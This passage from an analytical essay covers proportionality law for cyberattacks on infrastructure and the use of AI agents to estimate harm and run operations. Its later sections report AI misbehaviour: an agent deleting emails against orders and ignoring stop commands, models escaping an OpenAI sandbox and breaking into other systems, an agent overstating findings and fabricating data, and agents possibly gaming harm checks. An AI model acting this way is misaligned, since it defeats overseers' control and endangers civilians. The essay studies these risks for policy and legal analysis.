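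States also disagree about whether data are an "object" that an attacker can damage. Of the 11 that have taken a position, seven think data are or can be objects, two think they are not, and two want more study. If an operation erased a hospital's records, the seven could count the loss of the records as harm in itself. The two that think data are not objects would count only the consequences, such as an injury to a patient who received the wrong drug.

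### Harm that arrives later

Most military manuals do not restrict the rule to direct harm, and several expressly require commanders to count indirect harm. *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 summary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, includes both if they are foreseeable. The wording of Additional Protocol I supports this, because it requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but attaches no such condition to the harm. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they rejected proposals to count only harm close to the target. The British manual gives the example of an attack on a fuel depot that would send burning fuel into a residential area. A US Navy handbook mentions the deaths and injuries that may follow if an attack disrupts a power plant that supplies both a military headquarters and a hospital.

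CCDCOE's *Proportionality*, an entry in the same legal toolkit, identifies one manual with a different position, the 2016 edition of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. That manual describes the assessment as generally limited to immediate or direct harm. The Navy handbook, published a year later, includes indirect effects, so American practice is hard to summarise. The Department's examples concern remote economic harm, such as the jobs people lose when an attack destroys a tank factory. The case for counting a patient whose ventilator stops is much stronger, and the Department may not have had such patients in mind when it wrote the passage.

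Even when a commander must count indirect harm, not everything that civilians suffer counts. The treaty lists death, injury and damage to objects, and the Tallinn experts agreed that inconvenience, stress and fear do not qualify. Illness is disputed. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records a 2016 discussion in Quebec among about 20 experts, convened by the Red Cross and Université Laval. One expert thought it absurd to count a broken sewer pipe but ignore the children who fell ill when the sewage flooded their kindergarten. A few others thought that "injury" means physical trauma, so only the risk of dying from the illness would count. They added that illness is harder to estimate with the usual methods.

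Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a study for the British think tank Chatham House, counts disease as harm and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is difficult to measure. She doesn't treat displacement as harm in its own right, but would give more weight to the destruction of homes if it drives people out. Lost schooling and damage to the social fabric, which Figueiredo lists among the effects of attacks on infrastructure, do not fit any of the treaty's categories, so a commander can meet the legal standard with an estimate that leaves out much of the harm.

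### How far does foreseeability reach?

Gillard counts harm only if the attack causes it and a reasonable person in the attacker's place could have foreseen it. An attack causes any harm that would not have happened without it, except harm that comes from someone else's conduct rather than the attack's physical effects. The attacker therefore does not have to count the deaths of prisoners whom the enemy executes in revenge. But if an attack damages a water plant in a country that cannot import spare parts because of sanctions, the attacker must count the resulting disease, even though the sanctions make it worse. By this reasoning, a planner in 1991 could not have ignored deaths from dirty water in Iraq just because trade sanctions were also doing harm.

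Gillard's study does not cover cyberattacks, and her reference to "physical effects" is hard to apply to an operation whose only immediate effect is to stop a service. If a cyberattack shuts down a water plant and sanctions prevent its operators from restarting it, her reasoning suggests that the resulting disease should count, but the wording of her test leaves this open to dispute.

In Gillard's view, the number of steps between the attack and the harm and the time that passes matter because they can make the harm less likely, but neither is decisive. In Quebec, one expert would have counted only harm that follows in a single step, and some of the others wanted to exclude remote harm. One of them imagined an attack on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz that raised the price of oil, so that poor countries cut their bread subsidies and people died of malnutrition. This expert thought the commander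 did not have to count those deaths. Gisel also quotes a suggestion that a reasonable limit would be "days and weeks but not months and years". A limit of a few weeks would have excluded many of the deaths that researchers attributed to Hurricane Maria over the following six months.

The Quebec experts then considered a power station that supplies an enemy command post as well as civilians and hospitals. They agreed that a commander would have to count deaths and injuries from the loss of electricity at a hospital or a drinking water plant. They disagreed about heating. Some thought its loss relevant, especially if people might freeze to death, while two or so warned against overestimating the consequences of power cuts. One expert thought the loss of air conditioning irrelevant even in extremely hot countries. That view makes sense if the heat causes only discomfort, but it is hard to defend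 if people are likely to die of heat, as in the blackouts that Stone and colleagues simulated.

Foreseeable harm may still be unlikely. Gillard would include it but give it less weight. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability:

expected deaths = probability of the outcome × deaths if it happens

Multiplying the number of possible deaths by their probability gives a hypothetical 5 percent chance of 200 deaths the same weight as ten certain deaths. The law does not prescribe this formula, and a commander could reasonably worry more about the small chance of 200 deaths. But a commander cannot leave out harm just because it is hard to measure. One of the Quebec experts described a hospital with generators and a week's fuel that might receive more. The expert could not say how to evaluate the effects of a power cut there, but thought the commander had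 to consider them anyway.

### What a planner has to find out

Courts and lawyers judge a decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by what happened afterwards. Commanders could benefit from ignorance under this standard if they were free not to look for information. None of the Quebec experts disputed that commanders have to seek out relevant information that is reasonably available. Gillard adds that commanders who know more than they were required to find out must use that knowledge too.

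The experts were less certain whether commanders have a duty to seek specialist advice. They agreed that commanders must consult specialists who are readily available, but some thought it unrealistic to require every army to employ them. Others replied that an engineer or an epidemiologist can advise from another continent. The experts generally agreed that commanders need expert advice for cyber operations. The Red Cross specifies "appropriate technical expert advice", which a commander might take to mean advice about software. To foresee indirect harm, the commander would also need someone who understands hospitals or water supply.

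The law expects more of planners when they have more time, since troops under fire cannot commission a study of the local water supply. One of the Quebec experts argued that it was reasonable to require technical advice on the targets the US-led coalition had listed before it invaded Iraq in 2003, because the coalition had time to seek it. Some of the others saw such advice as good practice but not necessarily a legal duty. Planners who have spent months inside a utility's network would find it hard to argue that they lacked time. Secrecy does limit what they can find out, since asking the local hospital how much fuel it has could reveal the operation.

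Experience also changes what planners can foresee. One expert argued that, because of the effects of the 1991 power cuts in Iraq, armies in later wars could not call such harm hypothetical. In 2003 the coalition targeted parts of the Iraqi grid that engineers could repair more quickly, although another expert thought this might have been a policy choice rather than a legal duty.

Planners may also want to count less harm because they expect the damage to be repaired. Most of the Quebec experts rejected the idea that expected repairs could make an otherwise excessive attack lawful. The repairs might never happen, because the attacker might fail to capture the area or change its mind, and the enemy might spend its resources on fighting. Gillard would allow planners to consider repairs they can reasonably foresee, but would give them little weight in most cases. This matters for cyber operations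 because planners may claim that the damage is reversible. In Düsseldorf, the attackers handed over the decryption key, but the emergency department still took nearly two weeks to reopen.

### When soldiers and civilians share a power station

The law has no separate category for dual-use objects. A power station that supplies both an air base and a city is a military objective if it meets the legal test for one, and otherwise it is a civilian object. If it is a military objective, an army may be allowed to attack it, subject to proportionality. The dispute is whether the city's lost electricity counts as harm in itself.

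Suppose a power station supplies an air base and 50,000 homes, and a cyber operation would switch it off for six hours on a mild day. The planner reasonably expects that nobody will be hurt. On one view, there is no civilian harm to weigh, because the station is the target and nothing else is damaged. On the other view, the loss of electricity in the homes is itself harm, and it could make the operation unlawful if the military advantage were small enough. Both sides would count expected deaths in a hospital, so the dispute matters most for short outages, such as Ukraine's blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

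When an attack hits an object with military and civilian parts, the Red Cross and most of the Quebec experts would count the loss of its civilian use. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier, two lawyers at the University of Geneva, agree in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). They cite the manuals of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark, which treat the whole object as a military objective. By their account, commanders who follow this approach do not have to count that loss.

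That conclusion does not necessarily follow. The Red Cross also regards the whole power station as a military objective, but still counts what civilians lose. An American targeting publication from 2013, which Gisel cites, requires commanders to weigh the civilian need for electricity against the military benefit. American documents support different views on this point, as they do on indirect harm.

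The best-known judgment on lost civilian use concerns the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Croatian forces destroyed in 1993 during the war in Bosnia. In 2013, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the bridge was a military objective, but that destroying it was disproportionate because residents could no longer get food and medical supplies across the river. In 2017, the appeals judges declined to convict anyone for destroying the bridge because it was a military objective. They did not decide whether the attack had been disproportionate, so the authority of the earlier finding is uncertain.

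Kolb and Germanier argue that the loss of an object's civilian use matters even more in cyber operations, because code rarely causes explosions that hurt people nearby. They found only two cyberattacks that could have done so, both on steel plants. Their argument depends partly on how they classify harm. If a hospital loses power and someone there dies, they class the death as a result of the power station's lost civilian use. Lawyers who reject that category would still count the death as indirect harm.

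### Code that nobody can contain

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever advantage they bring. These include attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Kolb and Germanier count self-replicating code as indiscriminate if it may reach civilian systems at random, because nobody can predict or control its effects. Without a prediction of the harm, a commander cannot compare it with the military advantage, as proportionality requires.

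Biggio and Kastelic reach a similar conclusion about malware that spreads uncontrollably between military and civilian data, but only on the wider reading of "attack". The prohibition covers only attacks, so a state that takes the narrower reading could argue that it does not apply to code that erases files without breaking machinery, provided nobody expects deaths or injuries. Whether releasing malware like NotPetya is an indiscriminate attack may therefore depend as much on the definition of an attack as on how the code spreads.

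The ability to spread does not by itself make code indiscriminate. In *Scenario 28*, a hypothetical case from CCDCOE's legal toolkit, State A is at war with State B and wants to disable the system that B's armed forces use to coordinate combat. A's operators write self-copying malware that will ruin the system's computer consoles beyond repair. Because civilian consoles run the same software, they add a restriction to stop the malware from activating outside the military system. They still think there is a moderate likelihood that it will escape and ruin one civilian console in B and a large number in State C, which is not in the war. They expect considerable financial loss and minor disruption, but no deaths or injuries.

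In their analysis, Jonathan Horowitz and Florentina Pircher first ask whether this is an attack. It is, even under the view held by the majority of the Tallinn experts, because someone will have to replace the consoles. The coordination system is plainly a military objective, and Horowitz and Pircher presume that the restriction keeps the attack from being indiscriminate. The harm to count in State B is one ruined console. The lost money and connectivity do not count as separate harm, but they can make the loss of the console weigh more.

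Whether to count the harm in State C is a harder question. Lawyers have traditionally limited most of the law of armed conflict to the territory of the warring states, and some would leave out C's consoles for that reason. They also do not want to extend the proportionality rule's tolerance of some civilian harm to countries at peace. Others would count the consoles because the treaty sets no geographical limit on the harm. Horowitz and Pircher find more support for counting them. The choice can matter a great deal, since most of the economic damage from NotPetya appears to have fallen outside Ukraine.

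They conclude that the harm is arguably not excessive, even counting C's consoles, because the coordination system is so important to B's forces. But they think the attack would probably break the law of neutrality, a separate body of law that protects states outside a war. The harm in C is foreseeable and more than trivial, and C has a right to remain unaffected by the conflict. State A may therefore have to cancel an operation that the rule of proportionality would allow.

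In the hypothetical, State A's planners know roughly how likely the malware is to escape, which machines it would ruin and that nobody would die. Real planners would have to estimate these things. If some of C's consoles were in hospital laboratories, State A's planners would need to forecast deaths to complete the analysis.

### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who led the Russian air force's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who led the Black Sea Fleet. According to Courthouse News, these were the court's first warrants for attacks on electrical infrastructure. On 25 June the court announced warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister until May, and General Valery Gerasimov, according to RFE/RL's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrants For Russia's Ex-Defense Minister Shoigu, Top General Gerasimov*.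 All four warrants concern strikes between 10 October 2022 and at least 9 March 2023.

Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor at the time, argued in *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC on the issuance of arrest warrants* (Khan, 2024) that in the first case Russian forces had struck civilian objects. Some of the power plants and substations may have been military objectives, but he argued that the expected civilian harm from striking those was "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated advantage. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the commanders were responsible for both of these war crimes and for a crime against humanity. Moscow insisted that it had targeted only military facilities (The Courier, 2024).

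The charge of excessive harm is harder to prove than a breach of the rule. Under the court's statute the harm must be clearly excessive, while under the Protocol it need only be excessive. A prosecutor must also show that the accused knew the harm would be clearly excessive when launching the attack. Judges can issue a warrant on "reasonable grounds to believe", but a conviction would require far more evidence. Still, the warrants show that judges are willing to treat damage to a power grid as a possible crime of excessive harm.

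The warrants offer little help on how to count the harm. The court kept the details secret to protect witnesses, and the published version does not list the individual strikes. Nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges considered deaths from cold or interrupted medical care, or only deaths from explosions. DW describes the attacks in the June warrants as missile strikes, so the cases do not test how the rule applies to cyber operations.

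### Comparing lives with military advantage

Even with a perfect forecast, a commander must still weigh civilian deaths against, for example, several hours without enemy air defences. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal called these "unlike quantities and values". They have no common measure, so two honest commanders with the same facts could reach different conclusions. Gisel notes that military witnesses gave differing assessments at one of the tribunal's trials.

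Gillard accepts that civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure, but denies that this makes the rule useless. Human rights courts also weigh unlike things when they decide whether national security justifies restricting someone's rights. Commanders regularly make such judgments, and Gisel adds that they cancel attacks because of them. Some cases are easy. Military manuals agree that a commander may bomb an ammunition depot even if a farmer is ploughing the next field, but may not destroy a whole town to eliminate a small group of soldiers.

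Clear examples of excessive or acceptable harm do not show how to decide closer cases. A Belgian manual gives the bombing of an isolated fuel tanker in a densely populated city as an example of excessive harm. But in 2010, after a NATO airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers in Afghanistan, Germany's federal prosecutor concluded that even several dozen civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate. The military advantage was much greater in the second case because the strike was also meant to kill Taliban fighters, including a regional commander. The two judgments are therefore compatible, but neither shows how many deaths would have been too many.

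This limits how much a better forecast can achieve. Suppose planners expect ten deaths from a blackout, but the true figure could be anywhere from two to 50. The attack is lawful across that whole range if a reasonable commander would accept 100 deaths for the advantage in question, and unlawful across it if the commander would accept only one. A more precise forecast would change the decision only if the acceptable number lay between two and 50. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol advises commanders to let the interests of civilians prevail when they have reason to hesitate. A commander who followed that advice would not attack in the uncertain case, but the commentary is not binding, and the treaty prohibits only attacks whose expected harm is excessive.

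## Can AI agents make the estimate, and what changes when they also run the operation?

AI systems now forecast many world events about as well as the best human forecasters, so armed forces have a reason to ask them for estimates of civilian harm. But the systems have shown this skill on questions that differ from the one a planner has to answer. An agent that also carries out the operation may do something that nobody considered when making the estimate.

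### AI systems against human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

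Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The AI systems have also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were also concerned that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement, and that with so many systems taking the test, one will eventually do well by luck. The institute accepts that its human baseline grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

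Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI "bots" the same questions in the same months. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave it. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, so they typically gave the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 Metaculus measured a gap of only −1.25 on 99 questions. By summer it was −0.26, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best people may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

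The objection about old human scores does not apply to Metaculus, and its results also suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal. So it is reasonable to expect a good AI system to answer an ordinary question about next month's news about as well as an expert panel, and far more cheaply.

### Why harm is harder to forecast

A planner has to ask a conditional question, such as how many more people will die if the power goes off in a district for two days in January than if it stays on. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking to researchers at the institute, that conditional questions are still hard for AI forecasters. They are also hard to score, because nobody learns whether the forecast was right if the operation never happens.

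Tournament questions have clear answers. Metaculus asked, for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and the company publishes that number. To score a forecast of the deaths from Hurricane Maria, a judge would first have to choose among several studies with very different estimates.

AI systems do well at forecasting partly because they can read a great deal of public information quickly. This would help with some parts of a forecast of harm, such as the weather, the age of the population and death rates in past outages. It would help less with facts that nobody has published or perhaps even written down, such as whether a clinic's generator works or which laboratory it relies on.

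The Metaculus results include one encouraging sign for forecasting death tolls. In spring 2026 the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on questions with numeric answers, although they lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. But Metaculus had only 21 numeric questions, and it advises against giving these comparisons much weight.

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus reports a separate score for casualties or infrastructure failures. The closest questions are those ForecastBench builds from ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, but predicting how much violence a country will see is a different task from predicting how many people will die because a pumping station stopped. Machine-learning programs that predict how blackouts spread have done well on simulated grids, but they do not estimate deaths. A commander therefore cannot tell from these public scores whether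 an AI system's estimate of ten deaths is more likely to be off by two or by 200.

### A test of willingness to cause harm

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is a benchmark of language models in simulated wars that attaches numbers of civilian deaths to the models' decisions but does not test forecasting. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war among six invented countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 each played 30 runs, with a single model playing all six countries in each run. Over 14 turns, each country could send messages and choose up to three actions a turn from a list that ranged from peace talks to air strikes.

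To measure the harm, Drinkall searched a database of armed conflicts for the three deadliest attacks on each type of target between 2015 and 2024, and averaged the civilian deaths. For power facilities the three attacks were in Sudan, Syria and Ukraine:

(18 + 8 + 5) / 3 ≈ 10

Each simulated strike on a power facility therefore counted as ten deaths, and each strike on a hospital as 210. These are deaths reported in the attacks themselves. The value for a power facility is the same whether the strike cuts power to a village for an evening or to a city for a month. Drinkall recommends using the values only to compare models. The study's lists are also inconsistent about whether 86 is the value for a refugee camp or a school, which matters little for a rough comparison but would matter a great deal in a forecast.

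The models never saw these numbers. They received a short description of each action, such as a note that a strike on a power facility causes outages, and Drinkall assigned the deaths afterwards. The benchmark therefore shows which targets the models chose to hit. Two models that chose the same targets would get the same score even if only one of them understood the harm. Drinkall also left cyber operations out of the scoring.

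LLaMA attacked at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per run and Gemini 0.90. These are serious failures because the law forbids such strikes outright, but they were a small share of the models' choices. Each run allows up to 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so if LLaMA used all of them, about 1.4 percent were strikes on civilian targets. Picking at random from the list would have produced about 40 such strikes per run.

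All three models chose dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities much more often, about 15 to 17 times per run. Whether such a strike is lawful can depend on the expected harm, so a forecast matters most for these decisions. The benchmark does not show whether the models considered the harm.

The models also struck civilian targets more often as the runs went on, with the share of turns that included such a strike rising from 2.5 percent in the first four turns to 25.3 percent in the last five. The scenario may have encouraged this, since it began with a surprise attack and pressed several countries to respond. All three models are well behind today's best, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the rise is a reason to test agents over long periods, because a trial that stopped after four turns would have missed most of the harm.

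### Warnings about agents that run operations

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber agents could cause a catastrophe well before anyone builds a superintelligence. They say governments will probably build military agents to target electricity, water and fuel supplies, because the threat of cutting off a rival's supply gives them leverage. A small state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Fear of falling behind pushes governments to field agents before testing them properly.

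Another part of the argument is that operators could lose control of an agent. A drone that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Software needs neither, and if an agent spread copies of itself across many networks, defenders could never be sure they had removed them all. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent, and acknowledged that running a large model across scattered machines would be slow and difficult. They thought a well-funded state could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

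One objection is that agents are too brittle to work without supervision, especially against an enemy who tries to deceive them. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield because its traffic follows published rules, and that NotPetya and WannaCry spread around the world without any ability to adapt. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that agents could not do much damage, but it gives no reason to think anyone could predict the damage. An agent can read network traffic correctly without learning that a dialysis clinic depends on the server it is about to disable.

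Cyber operations are limited in size today by the scarcity of specialists, and researchers at IAPS, the think tank that analysed the 2025 campaign with Claude, expect agents to remove that limit. Their Just Security article *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a future type of agent that could do work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the attackers used up their prepared tools. With capable agents, an attacker could target a whole sector, such as energy, in parallel and without supervision.

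A sceptic can reply, with good evidence, that ordinary misuse of AI matters more than agents that escape or act on their own. In the 2025 campaign, according to IAPS, the agent exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. The attackers who hit American water systems in July 2026 also picked the least protected ones. If this pattern continues, most of the harm will come from people who use AI to carry out common attacks more often, and basic security will prevent much of it.

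Criminals who use AI to attack more hospitals do not estimate civilian harm, so a better method of estimation would not restrain them. It could help only an operator who wants to limit the harm, such as an army that intends to obey the law. Even if that operator has not entirely lost control of an agent, the estimate is wrong if the agent completes its task by a route the planner did not foresee.

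### What the agent's choices do to the estimate

When an agent can complete a task in several ways, the expected harm is an average over all of them:

expected harm = Σ (probability that the agent takes a course of action × harm if it does)

In an invented example, an agent does what its planner expects in 95 percent of runs and harms nobody. In the other 5 percent, it disables a system that the target shares with a hospital, and 40 people die. The expected harm is 0.05 × 40, or two deaths per run. A planner who didn't foresee the second behavior will estimate zero, however carefully they studied the first.

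The more an operator decides beforehand, the fewer courses of action are open to the agent. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) describe five levels of instruction in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*. At the most specific level, a person fixes the target, the method and each step. At the next three, the software chooses first the technique, then the whole method, then the particular targets within a set. At the least specific, a person states only an aim, such as disrupting a military fuel network, and the software decides which sites to attack and how. They devised the scale to settle a legal question about who takes part in a war, but it also shows when an estimate is possible. Planners can find out who depends on a named target, but if they have only an aim, they would have to estimate the harm from attacking sites that nobody has chosen yet.

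Operators can keep an agent to a narrow task by giving it strict instructions, but instructions can fail. Saito and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which a user told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but take no action itself. As the session went on, the software condensed its record of the conversation to save space and dropped the restriction. The agent began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut the program down. In a military operation, an agent might lose an instruction not to attack a hospital in the same way.

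Limits built into an agent's environment can also fail. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of models on a cybersecurity task inside a sandbox, an isolated system meant to contain them. In pursuit of this narrow task, the models found previously unknown security flaws, escaped and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had not intended the escape or the break-ins. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* calls this the most prominent of several such incidents that summer.

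These incidents are strong evidence about predictability because OpenAI had built the models and the sandbox and could study both for as long as it liked. A military planner would know much less about an enemy's network. But the public hears about the tests that went wrong and not about the many that went as expected, so the incidents show that such surprises happen but not how often.

Testing can put an upper limit on how often, but a fairly loose one. If an agent completes 300 trials with no unintended action, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100. At that rate, an operation that used 100 agents would have a 63 percent chance of at least one unintended action:

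1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the real operation. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that an agent's behaviour varies with its surroundings and changes as it gains new tools, so one that passes a security assessment may later behave less safely in a different setting or with new tools.

Scale can also make the total estimate worse because copies of the same model may share errors. If 100 separate teams each estimated the harm from a different attack, some would guess too high and others too low, and the errors would partly cancel. If these errors were independent and similar in size, the relative error in the total would be about a tenth of the error in a single estimate. But 100 copies of the same model may all overlook the same kind of dependence. Their errors would then point in the same direction, and the total would be no more reliable than one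 estimate.

An agent's speed removes a chance to correct mistakes. Human operators who discover halfway through that a network also serves a clinic can stop and ask for advice. The IAPS researchers think that cyber operations between rivals have rarely escalated partly because governments could pause, redirect or abort them. An agent may have finished before anyone reads its first report. A commander could require it to stop and wait before any step that disrupts a service, but would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

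An agent could also improve the estimate, because it can learn things inside the target network that no planner could have known, including which civilian organisations use that network. If it reported these discoveries and waited, the commander would have a better forecast than before the operation began. The reports would have to be truthful, however, and IAPS notes that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up data in the 2025 campaign.

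The agent would also be judging whether its own operation should continue. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite work at the US government's AI standards centre which found that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and game the checks on them. A limit on expected deaths is one such check, and an agent that has learned to complete tasks might underestimate the harm because a higher figure would end the operation, as an ambitious officer might. A separate system that isn't rewarded for the operation's success could make the estimate, but if it ran on a similar model it might miss the same things.

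### American policy since March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House published President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America, which promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. The IAPS researchers read this as a shift from using AI as a security tool to using agents to defend and attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the strategy treats offensive operations as a more routine part of statecraft, while European governments put more weight on regulation and legal restraint.

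The government has since begun working more closely with AI companies. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI and Google, to use their models on classified systems. In June there were reports that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos, a model it has not released to the public, in offensive cyber operations.

That summer a presidential memorandum ordered a programme that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with government oversight. It forbids operations likely to cause death or serious injury. According to the Just Security article, nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents.

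A ban on operations "likely" to kill works only if someone can forecast deaths. Read literally, it would allow an operation with a 10 percent chance of killing 50 people, because that operation is unlikely to kill anyone, even though its expected toll is five deaths.

The article's proposed safeguards include testing agents on simulated networks, monitoring them in real time, giving operators a way to shut them down and keeping logs that nobody can alter. These would make an agent's actions more predictable. They would help less with the later steps of a forecast, such as estimating harm to patients, because a simulated network doesn't include the people who depend on it.

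Others want senior officials to decide. The IAPS researchers recommend that high-risk operations with the most capable agents require authorisation from the executive and a documented risk assessment. They also recommend that governments affirm that existing norms protecting civilian infrastructure cover agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for political approval, risk assessments and clear red lines around hospitals and critical civilian infrastructure.

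The red lines are easier to apply than a documented risk assessment, because an operator can obey them without predicting how many people would die. An assessment needs a method for estimating harm, and the published methods for cyber operations are largely untested, so an official who signs an assessment may be approving a guess.

### May software make the judgement?

No treaty expressly says that a human must decide whether an attack is proportionate. Those who think the law requires this point to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty to assess proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A duty of this kind requires someone who can be held responsible for breaking it. The legal standard of the reasonable commander also seems to imply a human. In 2019 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed, in non-binding principles,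 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The opposing argument is that the law governs the decision and leaves commanders free to choose their tools. They already rely on software and tables to estimate how many people a bomb might kill. A commander could also judge in advance that an attack on any target within a defined set would be lawful. Ethicists have had a similar debate about robots. Dubber and Lazar contrast Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons are unethical if nobody can justly be held responsible for what they do, with Ronald Arkin, who proposed in 2009 a design for robots meant to behave more ethically than human soldiers.

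The two sides partly agree, because both require a person who understands what they are approving. An officer who names a target, sets a time limit and knows the worst result those limits allow has made a judgement, even if software then picks the method, but an officer who gives an agent an aim without knowing what could result has not. In 2021 the Red Cross similarly called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. It was mainly considering physical weapons, but the same objection could apply to an agent attacking a power grid.

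Requiring a person to approve each step helps only if that person can assess the step. Saito and colleagues expect approval to protect less as agents get better at generating and presenting the options. A person also cannot review the decisions of dozens of busy agents with much care. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, some 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly ninety agents each, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak.

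AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting without human oversight, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. It is unclear whether such a limit would cover an operation to switch off a power station, because the people running the operation could say they were targeting equipment, even if patients were likely to die as a result.

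### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether they use soldiers or software. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the state is still responsible when an agent chooses its own targets or goes beyond its instructions, but they expect it to become harder to prove who launched the agent and what it was supposed to do.

Individual officers may escape punishment more easily when an agent makes the estimate. An officer who honestly believed an agent's estimate of no deaths would lack the knowledge that the International Criminal Court requires to convict someone of launching an excessive attack. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but an agent is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Prosecutors might still argue that releasing an unpredictable agent was reckless, but it is uncertain whether recklessness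 would be enough for the excessive attack charge. The state could then owe compensation for deaths even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

Saito and colleagues found a related gap in the rules on civilians who join in a war. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under 2009 Red Cross guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes it. A volunteer who uses a language model to write an attack program and then launches it meets the first test, as does one who approves every step that an agent proposes.

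A volunteer who gives an agent an aim and walks away seems to meet neither condition. The agent makes many decisions between the launch and the harm, so the harm is more than one step from the launch. The volunteer is also not part of a concrete operation, because the agent has not yet worked out what to do and no other people are involved whose conduct the law could assess. The guidance therefore puts this volunteer in the same class as scientists and weapons makers, who support the war only indirectly. Saito and colleagues think this contradicts the purpose of the rule, since the volunteer deliberately launched an attack on a chosen enemy.

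One could object that a self-spreading worm also acts long after its author releases it, and that the law still treats the author as the cause. Saito and colleagues answer that a worm carries out decisions its author has already written into it, while an agent makes new ones. That distinction is clear enough for deciding who took part in an attack, but less clear for predicting harm, because the makers of NotPetya had not chosen Heritage Valley's hospitals either.

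A commander probably could not use this reasoning to leave out harm that resulted from the agent's own decisions. The test of causation for direct participation in hostilities is unusually strict, and even indispensable help, such as making the weapon, can be too indirect to meet it. Gillard's test for proportionality is broader, and its exception for other people's conduct would not cover an agent, because the agent is the attacker's own instrument.

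The answer would then depend on what was foreseeable. After the incidents of summer 2026, a commander could hardly claim that an agent leaving its intended network was unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which network it would enter next.
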